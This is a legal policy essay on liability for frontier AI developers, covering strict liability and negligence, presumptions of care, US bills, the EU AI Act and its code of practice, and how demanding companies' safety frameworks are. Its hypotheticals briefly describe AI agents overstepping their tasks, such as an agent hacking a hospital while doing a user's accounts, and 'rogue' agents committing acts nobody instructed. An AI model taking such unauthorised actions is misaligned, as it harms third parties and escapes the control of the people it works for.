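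Courts may not adopt strict liability either. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts rarely extend the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after it has left the manufacturer's control.

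Deliberate misuse is a further complication, although one precedent helps the families. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves set off explosives in a storage magazine near Anchorage, and the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the magazine strictly liable. A model that runs on its developer's own servers resembles those explosives in one respect, because the developer still controls it. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like an object its manufacturer has sold.

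### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. The stricter one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent."

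The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The sixty deaths in the invented case would fall short of the hundred required, so the families would have to rely on negligence unless the attack met another threshold. Illinois's SB 3444 had a similar threshold but relaxed liability above it. The Institute's threshold is easier to defend, though it's still odd for the rule to change completely at the hundredth death.

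If several developers contributed to a model, for example if one trained it and another modified it, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. A developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. Businesses that merely used or hosted the model would not be liable under the bill, and the developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses.

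In a one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that requiring proof of negligence puts an impossible burden on victims, because the important design and safety decisions happen inside a few companies. The burden would be heavy but not impossible, since courts can order a company to hand over documents. The summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of harm, but the bill itself covers harm "caused by a frontier AI model" and does not explain when a model has caused something that criminals did with its help. Developers would certainly contest causation in such cases.

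The second model bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2026) summary, developers, distributors and deployers could share liability, and the bill would give courts a list of factors for deciding whether a model was defective. This is less of a break with existing law. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as mixing strict rules with rules that resemble negligence, and courts have more often than not declined to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical product.

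A presumption of care would have no effect on a claim under the ARCH Act, because the claim does not depend on carelessness. A developer could prove that it took perfect care and still lose. The presumption would help only against a separate negligence claim, which the bill preserves. Under the product liability bill, a presumption worded as broadly as the Texas one for manufacturers could matter a great deal, because a developer might argue that good risk management shows that its model was not defective.

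Unlike a presumption of reasonable care, a safe harbor can also block strict liability claims if the legislature writes it broadly enough, as SB 3444 would have done for critical harm. Supporters of strict liability therefore have much more reason to worry about a broad safe harbor than about a presumption.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan took up part of this approach in Congress. On October 7, 2026, she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The draft covers harm caused by developers' AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that reasonable care would not be a defense.

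The CLAIM Act would mainly help people harmed by an AI agent that did something nobody told it to do. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." The main US hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent. A victim could sue for negligence today, but could win against a careful developer only under the CLAIM Act.

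The families in the invented case might gain nothing from the act because three people deliberately used the model to make a pathogen. A law about agents fits better when the model itself chose the harmful step.

Under a competing Senate bill, liability would still depend on the developer's care. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, Stanciuc reports. Hawley spoke of reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users when he announced his plans, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). If Congress chose either test, developers would want a presumption that following their frameworks satisfied it.

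The two camps' positions are compatible, because a state could treat adherence to a framework as ordinary evidence in most cases and impose strict liability for the few harms large or strange enough to justify it. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations, and also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

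### Unpredictable verdicts

The evidence-only view leaves developers with the uncertainty that makes them want protection. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that few precedents establish how careful an AI company has to be or who pays when an agent causes harm. States may also disagree with each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the situation to suits against gun manufacturers over mass shootings, where state courts have taken very different approaches.

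Defenders of negligence law reply that the standard is unclear at first for every new technology and that decided cases gradually clarify it. Calo points out that negligence law has pushed companies toward better computer security. But most claims settle without a judgment, which leaves no precedent, and those that don't can take years, by which time the tests in dispute may be obsolete. Catastrophes are also rare, so there will be the fewest precedents where developers most want guidance. LawAI, a group that researches law and AI, told the US Senate that courts are confined to the cases before them and may respond slowly.

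A legislature can make the standard more predictable without adding a presumption. It could require tests of a certain length or kind and let juries decide whether unusual facts called for more. Developers would then know the minimum in advance, although a jury could still decide in hindsight that they should have done more.

Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm its model causes whether or not it was careful. This helps insurers, who need only estimate how often a model will cause harm and how much. It does not make the amount of damages or the proof of causation more predictable. Careful companies will also sometimes have to pay, which is the outcome supporters of a safe harbor most want to prevent.

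### Damages larger than a developer can pay

Strict liability can give a developer too little reason to take care when the developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. Consider a developer worth $2 billion that is choosing between the same two safety programs, which leave a 0.2% and a 0.3% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Because the developer can lose no more than $2 billion, its expected liability is $4 million with due care and $6 million with the weaker program. Precautions cost $10 million and $6 million respectively, which brings the totals to $14 million and $12 million, so the developer chooses the weaker program.

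Negligence law does better here if courts make no mistakes. Due care costs the developer $10 million and removes all its liability, while the weaker program still costs $12 million. The table compares the two rules in millions of dollars, assuming that victims can prove causation.

| Developer's worth | Rule | Total cost of due care | Total cost of weaker program | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
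| $2 billion | Negligence | 10 | 12 | Due care |
| $2 billion | Strict liability | 14 | 12 | Weaker program |
| $10 billion | Negligence | 10 | 36 | Due care |
| $10 billion | Strict liability | 30 | 36 | Due care |

With these figures, strict liability encourages due care only if the developer is worth more than $4 billion. Negligence encourages it in developers worth as little as about $1.3 billion, because a careful developer escapes liability entirely. A safe harbor would add the same kind of reward, but only if its conditions required due care.

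The biggest AI companies are worth far more than $4 billion and could pay for a $10 billion disaster, but not a $1 trillion one. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for enormous harms even when a company could pay more. Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases and compulsory insurance. Insurers would have reason to inspect a developer's tests and charge more if they were poor. But insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks, and the ARCH Act does not require insurance.

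Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that they would probably prefer regulation to tort law if they had to choose. A regulator can require precautions before anyone dies, and its orders apply whether or not the company could pay for a disaster. These advantages are a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone, but they do not support a presumption, which would weaken lawsuits without adding any regulation.

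### Proving causation

Causation is a serious obstacle under either view, though a smaller one under strict liability. Suppose the jury in the negligence suit sees an 80% chance that longer tests would have revealed the danger. Assuming at each step that the earlier ones hold, it also sees a 90% chance that the company would then have added safeguards, a 70% chance that these would have stopped the attackers, and an 80% chance that the attackers would not have succeeded another way. The chance that all four steps hold is about 40%, so the families should lose even though each step is more likely than not.

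Under strict liability, the families do not have to show what better tests would have achieved. They only have to prove that the attackers would have failed without the model, and the probability of that is 80% in this example. For victims, this may be a bigger advantage than not having to prove carelessness.

A person whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model. The ARCH Act lets victims recover from any developer that helped build the model responsible, but it would not help someone who cannot tell which of three unrelated models the thief used. A legislature could go further and, once a victim has shown that a developer's model probably could have contributed, require the developer to prove that it did not. Some developers would then pay for harm they did not cause.

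Courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably find fault without examining the underlying data. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that hacks a hospital while doing its user's accounts. It works much less well for the pathogen attack, because the attackers' own knowledge could also explain what happened. Better access to a company's internal records would help the families whichever rule applied.

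### The incentive to join voluntary schemes

Supporters of a presumption also warn that without legal protection, developers will not volunteer for outside review. But a favorable review would still help a developer in court if it counted only as evidence, and lawmakers can require reviews, as Illinois has done for large developers.

Under strict liability, a certificate would not help a developer in court. The developer would pay for a review only if it expected the reviewer to find problems worth fixing, or if an insurer or customer insisted on one. Fewer developers might seek a review, but those that did would have no reason to look for a lenient reviewer to win legal protection.

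Strict liability could also make developers more willing to write down what worries them. In a negligence suit, an engineer's memo doubting the tests is damaging because it suggests that the company knew of a danger and ignored it. Under strict liability, the company has to pay whether or not it was careless, so the memo does much less harm, though it could still help to prove causation or support punitive damages.

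## The case for a presumption before regulators but not against injured people

Most objections to a presumption concern injured people who might lose good claims. But a developer also answers to regulators, who can act before anyone gets hurt and can keep asking questions until they have an answer. Supporters of a split rule would therefore make it easier for a developer that followed a recognised standard to prove its compliance to a regulator, while letting people injured by its model keep every claim they have now. European product law has worked roughly this way since the 1980s.

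### Why a regulator can presume more than a court

A regulator that wrongly trusts a developer can correct the mistake later. Suppose the company in the invented case had told a European regulator that its tests met an official standard. The regulator could have accepted this in March, heard from a whistleblower in June and demanded new tests in July. But a court that wrongly presumes the company took care usually ends the families' case for good.

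Regulators also have to decide which developers to examine first. Suppose a regulator oversees 30 models and has the staff to examine ten of them closely each year. Twenty come from developers that follow a recognised standard, and two of those have poor safeguards. The other ten come from developers that don't, and four of those have poor safeguards. The regulator would find two of the six bad models on average if it picked ten at random, but four if it examined the ten outside the standard. Trusting the developers that follow the standard is therefore a good policy for the regulator, even though it is wrong about two models. But that policy doesn't help a person injured by one of those two, and a court hearing the person's case has time to examine the model involved.

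Another argument for the distinction is fairness. A fine is a punishment, and a company can reasonably complain if the state punishes it for doing what an official standard recommended. Damages compensate an injured person for a loss, and that person never agreed to the standard. The state has more right to limit its own power to punish than to limit that person's claim.

In the United States, Colorado's repealed AI Act included a presumption of reasonable care that applied in suits by the Attorney General. Such a presumption makes sense only where a regulator enforces a duty to manage risk well. California's Attorney General can ask whether a developer followed its framework but mostly not whether the framework was adequate, so a presumption of adequacy would have almost no effect there. The European Union does impose a duty to manage risk well.

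### The presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks, and imposes heavier duties for those with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act uses a presumption against developers to identify these models. According to the European Commission's guidance, a model is presumed to have top-level capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model reached the threshold.

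*Article 55* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out those duties. A provider must evaluate its model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties cover whether a provider's measures are adequate as well as whether it carries them out, so a provider whose tests were too easy could break Article 55 while following its own framework perfectly.

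A provider can prove compliance most securely through a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Under *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law presumes that a model conforming to such a standard meets the Act's obligations, but only "to the extent that those standards cover" them. Conforming to a standard on testing for biological weapons would therefore create no presumption about the security of the model's weights. The presumption also applies only after the standard's reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds the condition that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must have assessed the standard as suitable.

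Here the basic fact is that the model conforms to the standard, and the presumed fact is that the provider has met a particular duty in the AI Act. The law does not presume that the provider took reasonable care or that the model is safe. Article 40 does not say how a regulator rebuts the presumption, but under EU product law an authority can generally show that a product breaks the legal requirement despite meeting the standard. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, without first proving a breach, when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk.

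For now, all this is largely theoretical for frontier developers, because no harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet.

### What the code of practice gives a provider

Independent experts drafted the code of practice with advice from companies, governments and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Under *Article 53*, a provider may "rely on codes of practice" to "demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55 repeats this rule for models with systemic risk. Both articles mention a presumption only in the sentences about harmonised standards.

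Suppose the company in the invented case had signed the code and followed it. If the code created a presumption, the AI Office would have to accept that the company's tests were state of the art until it had evidence that they were not. The code creates no presumption, so the AI Office would weigh the company's adherence along with all the other evidence when deciding whether the tests fell short.

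The code's text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". That wording alone would have left room for a rebuttable presumption, which isn't conclusive either. EU lawmakers removed the doubt when they amended the Act in July 2026. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that the codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

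The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes its assessment. The two articles still refer to an "approved" code, but the recital explains that providers can rely on one assessed as adequate. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the current code is adequate.

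Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission promises signatories "increased trust" and will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code, which is the triage argument in practice. But a provider gets these advantages only for the chapters it signs. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way.

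A provider can refuse to sign the code without breaching the Act, but it must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The provider has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's. The code remains the benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

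The code is a better standard than a developer's own framework. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework, as California does, but it also sets requirements for the quality of the tests. For example, where a risk comes from misuse, testers should try to get as much out of the model as realistic attackers could. Testing the model with single questions for a few days would probably not have met that requirement, even though the company's framework allowed it.

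### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. The Commission had promised that, for the year before then, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement had begun and announced a secure channel for whistleblowers. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

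On August 24, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler writes that the office expected providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

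The EU AI Office has few people to read the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the office's evaluation unit at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With so few people, the office will have to accept many of the answers without checking them, whether or not the law creates a presumption.

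The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million, and none of it goes to victims. To impose a fine under *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must also consider the provider's commitments under the code when setting the amount, though the article does not require a lower fine for signatories. A provider that had followed the code could argue that it was not negligent, even if its tests fell short of Article 55. The Commission is free to reject that argument, but this is the closest the Act comes to treating adherence as proof of care.

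### Presumptions that help injured people

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 eases that burden with several rebuttable presumptions.

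A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

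Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would still face excessive difficulty after seeing the manufacturer's evidence need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This second rule will matter most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, and much less in Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already the balance of probabilities.

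If the hypothetical attack had happened in Europe, the families could argue that people are entitled to expect a public AI model not to help strangers make a pathogen. They could also seek the presumption of a defect by proving that the company's testing violated Article 55. The company would reply that Article 55 regulates developers' conduct rather than product safety, and courts have not yet decided whether that is correct. Proving that the company broke a commitment in the code would not trigger the presumption, because the code is voluntary. The attackers' crime would not reduce the company's liability if a defect in the model had also contributed to the deaths.

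The company could not defeat the claim merely by showing that it had followed the code. The directive excuses a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but no law requires a company to follow a voluntary code. In most countries, the company could escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defense under the previous directive and held that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the industry's usual practice. If published research had already shown that months of testing revealed such dangers, the company could not defend itself by showing that its competitors also tested for only a few days.

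Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, lost data and damage to property that they don't use solely for work. A business that loses money when an AI agent shuts down its systems therefore has no claim.

The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped in some of those cases. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including claims by companies. The claimant would have had to prove that the defendant had breached a legal duty meant to prevent the harm, that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would also have had to find that proving this link was excessively difficult.

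The proposed presumption could have changed the outcome of the earlier causation example. The families lost because the four steps they had to prove had only about a 40% chance of all holding. The presumption would have covered the first three, from longer tests revealing the danger to the added safeguards working. The families would then have had to prove only that the attackers would have failed without the model, which was 80% likely. To rebut the presumption, the company would have had to show that better tests would probably have made no difference. On the same figures, the chance of that was just under 50%, so the company would narrowly have failed.

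The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so later that year. Outside product liability, claimants in Europe therefore still depend on national rules of proof.

### Britain's approved codes

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 creates a presumption that arises from breaking a code rather than following one. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, can approve codes of practice with the government's consent. Under section 17, failing to follow an approved code does not in itself make anyone liable. But in a criminal trial, once the prosecutor proves that the defendant failed to follow a relevant provision, the court must treat the matter covered by that provision as proved unless the defendant satisfies the court that it obeyed the law in another way.

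Suppose a code calls for hotels to keep a written plan for controlling the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. A hotel has no plan, and the regulator prosecutes it for failing to control the risk. The hotel can win only if it satisfies the court that it controlled the bacteria by other means. Section 17 gives no presumption to a hotel that did follow the code, but the codes themselves include the regulator's assurance that following their advice is enough to comply with the law on the matters they cover.

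For AI, a similar code could call for weeks of skilled testing. A developer that stopped after three days would have to prove that its shorter tests were as good. Developers could use better methods, but they would bear the risk of being wrong. The AI Act treats providers outside its code in a similar way, although the British rule has a more serious consequence because it decides part of a criminal case.

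Section 17 applies only in criminal proceedings, so it doesn't directly help injured people. In 2013 Parliament removed the right to sue for breach of most health and safety regulations, so an injured worker now generally has to prove negligence and can rely on the code only as evidence. This limit is odd, because the worker needs the help more than a prosecutor, who has inspectors and powers to demand documents.

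The table compares the presumptions. It leaves out the EU's code of practice, which creates none.

| Rule | Who is helped | Trigger | How the opponent defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, harmonised standards | Provider, before the regulator | The model conforms to the standard | Show that the model or provider breaks the obligation anyway |
| Product Liability Directive, defect | Injured person | Withheld evidence, breach of a mandatory safety rule, or obvious malfunction | Show that the product was not defective |
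| Product Liability Directive, causation | Injured person | An established defect and damage typical of it | Show that the defect did not cause the damage |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Injured person | A breach of duty that probably influenced a harmful output | Show that the breach did not lead to the output |
| Health and Safety at Work Act, section 17 | Prosecutor | Breach of a relevant provision of an approved code | Satisfy the court that the defendant obeyed the law another way |

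### Can the two settings stay separate?

A developer that satisfies a regulator will tell the civil court about it. Nothing in the AI Act stops a provider from pointing out that the Commission endorsed the code and that the AI Office never objected to its model. If the office examined the tests closely, a judge should take its view seriously. But the office may have stayed silent because none of its 36 evaluators had time to examine them. A jury could easily miss that distinction, especially if it anchors on the official standard as Yablon describes.

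Lawmakers could forbid any mention of the regulator in a civil trial, but a careful developer would then lose some of its best evidence. A better rule would admit what the regulator examined and concluded, but give the presumption itself no effect in the civil case. Victims would also need access to the material the regulator examined. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the information that providers give regulators, so a company might cite a favorable outcome while victims could not see the file behind it. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by letting courts order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case.

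Industry influence over the standard is a harder problem. Companies supply many of the experts who write technical standards, and a presumption makes control of the text more valuable. Article 40 calls for balanced representation, but victims' groups can rarely afford to send an engineer to years of committee meetings. Developers also have leverage over the code. The Commission invites signatories to sign each updated version, and they can withdraw at any time, so an update that required much longer tests might drive some of them away. Leaving would bring them limited benefit, since they would still have to show that their own measures were adequate. Under Article 56, the Commission can impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

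A weak standard does less damage if victims can still challenge it in court, which is a strong reason not to apply the presumption to their claims. In the families' suit, the company would have to defend its tests on their merits, even if the tests met a standard written by its own industry.

Standards can also be late. The code was due by May 2, 2025 and appeared on July 10. The standards for high-risk systems fell much further behind, and the European Union gave their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead without a harmonised standard because providers could use the code or prove compliance in another way. A legislature that wants a presumption should therefore start the underlying duty on a fixed date, whether or not the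 standard is ready.

The European code suggests that developers can have reason to follow a standard even if it doesn't protect them from lawsuits. It offers neither a presumption nor protection from civil claims, yet the Commission lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta is not on the list. The comparison with a purely voluntary scheme isn't exact, because these companies had to comply with the AI Act anyway and the code was probably the easiest way to do it.

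## Does following a framework show that risk is adequately managed?

The four positions first disagree on the factual question of how much following a framework reveals about the quality of a developer's risk management. The answer depends on how much more likely careful developers are than careless ones to pass as having followed their frameworks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 of 100 careful developers and 60 of 100 careless ones would pass. Of the 150 that pass, 90 are careful, so learning that a developer passed raises the chance that it was careful from 50% to only 60%. If outside verification cut the number of careless developers that pass from 60 to 15, the chance would rise to 90 in 105, or about 86%.

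The chance that a developer who passes is careful depends mainly on how many careless developers pass. If all 100 careful developers passed, that chance would rise only from 60% to 62.5%. A presumption could also lead more careless developers to pass by giving them a reason to write frameworks that are easy to follow. If 80 of them passed, adherence would raise the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to just 53%.

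Breaching a framework is stronger evidence about a developer's care than following it, so a statute that rewarded adherence and ignored breaches would rely on the weaker evidence. In the original example, 10 careful and 40 careless developers fail to follow their frameworks, so a proven breach lowers the chance that a developer was careful from 50% to 20%.

A careless developer can pass by breaking its framework without anyone noticing, or by writing one so undemanding that careless work satisfies it. California has done little about unnoticed breaches. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Audits would help catch breaches, but they wouldn't help with undemanding frameworks. The 86% figure is therefore based on the assumption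 that the verifier judges the tests themselves, as an IVO would under the FRONTIER Act.

### How demanding the published frameworks are

The most detailed study of the documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework got 0% for a criterion it never mentioned and 100% for one it met to the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

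The table gives percentage scores for five leading developers. The last row combines the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion.

| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |
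| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Median of all twelve | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Best on each criterion | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 |

Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately ambitious benchmark, and nuclear operators have had decades to develop practices that AI companies are only starting on. An overall score of 34% therefore does not mean that a company is 34% safe. The comparison with the bottom row matters more in a negligence case. A company that copied its rivals' best commitments would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that many missing precautions are practical. However, some of the best commitments come from smaller companies, which may find it easier to promise things they will rarely have to do.

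The result that most weakens the case for a presumption is that every company scored below 25% on defining the level of risk it will accept in terms an outsider could verify. Following such a framework cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because the framework does not define acceptable risk. Audits may not show this either. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in the study, outside reviewers would check "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" about once a year.

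The study can overrate or underrate a company. It gives credit for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and it gives no credit for good work that a company leaves out of its framework. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that scored 34%.

A newer rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers more than the framework documents. Experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, and no company scored above a C+, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with scores between 0.33 and 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's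 *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its top two companies are the same as SaferAI's.

Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), saw a "persistent gap" between what companies published and what they did. This gap would matter less if the published standards were high. None of these ratings measures how many careless developers would pass as following their frameworks, but together they make the 60% in the example look plausible.

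### Vague thresholds and the freedom to proceed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. One of its thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic decides how much help is significant. It acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

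Even a threshold that includes a number leaves room for judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other things, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise see. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents from November 2026. In a securities filing of November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. In the technical report on its newest model, dated a day earlier, it stated that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But a court applying a presumption would have to decide whether a safeguard tied to that threshold was due for the model, for the company, or for neither yet.

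The decision to go ahead is also largely discretionary. The OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues scored makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks," and lets it decide without its internal safety advisers. Executives could therefore overrule those advisers and still follow the framework. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out who decides on a release and on what basis. Their records might prove that the right people made a decision without showing whether it was a good one.

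Developers have a reasonable excuse for writing vague frameworks, since a precise test may be obsolete by the time the next model is ready. But the more a framework leaves to later judgment, the less a court learns by finding that the developer followed it.

### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks make a developer's safeguards depend on what other companies do. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. If the company in the invented case had used Meta's wording, it could have argued that a rival's model would have helped the three attackers equally well and that its own model therefore never reached the threshold. Google DeepMind added a provision in 2025 that lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

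Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but promises to stay in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing so too. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

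That is a serious argument, but if every company relies on it, they can all follow their frameworks and still collectively take too little care. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion attack as long as either model lacks strong safeguards. Those safeguards cost $20 million per company. If only one company adds them, attackers use the other model and the risk stays the same. If both add them, they spend $40 million in total and prevent $100 million in expected harm. Under clauses like Meta's, each company could cite the other's lack of safeguards as a reason not to add its own.

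Learned Hand's formula has the same problem if a court looks at one company alone, because that company's safeguards would not have lowered the probability of an attack when the attackers could have used a rival's model instead. A jury can at least ask whether the rival's model really was as useful to these attackers. A presumption based on adherence would discourage that question, since a company whose framework let it take the rival's model into account would already have proved the basic fact, that it followed its framework.

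### Frameworks that change

A developer can also keep following its framework by changing it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish and justify a material change but does not stop it from lowering its standards. In May, the company in the hypothetical case could have cut the required testing from six weeks to three days. It could then have run the tests in June and released the model in July while staying in compliance.

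Stelling and colleagues tracked two revisions in detail. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in the August 2025 version it said only that it "may" give outside testers access to unredacted documents. It also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. When Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to version 3.0 of its framework in 2025, it removed an example from its threshold for AI research that mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with a reference to the "appropriate governance function."

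Neither company clearly justified these changes, so outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, were improvements. A company may have learned that a threshold was badly designed, for example, or simplified a document while tightening its internal practice.

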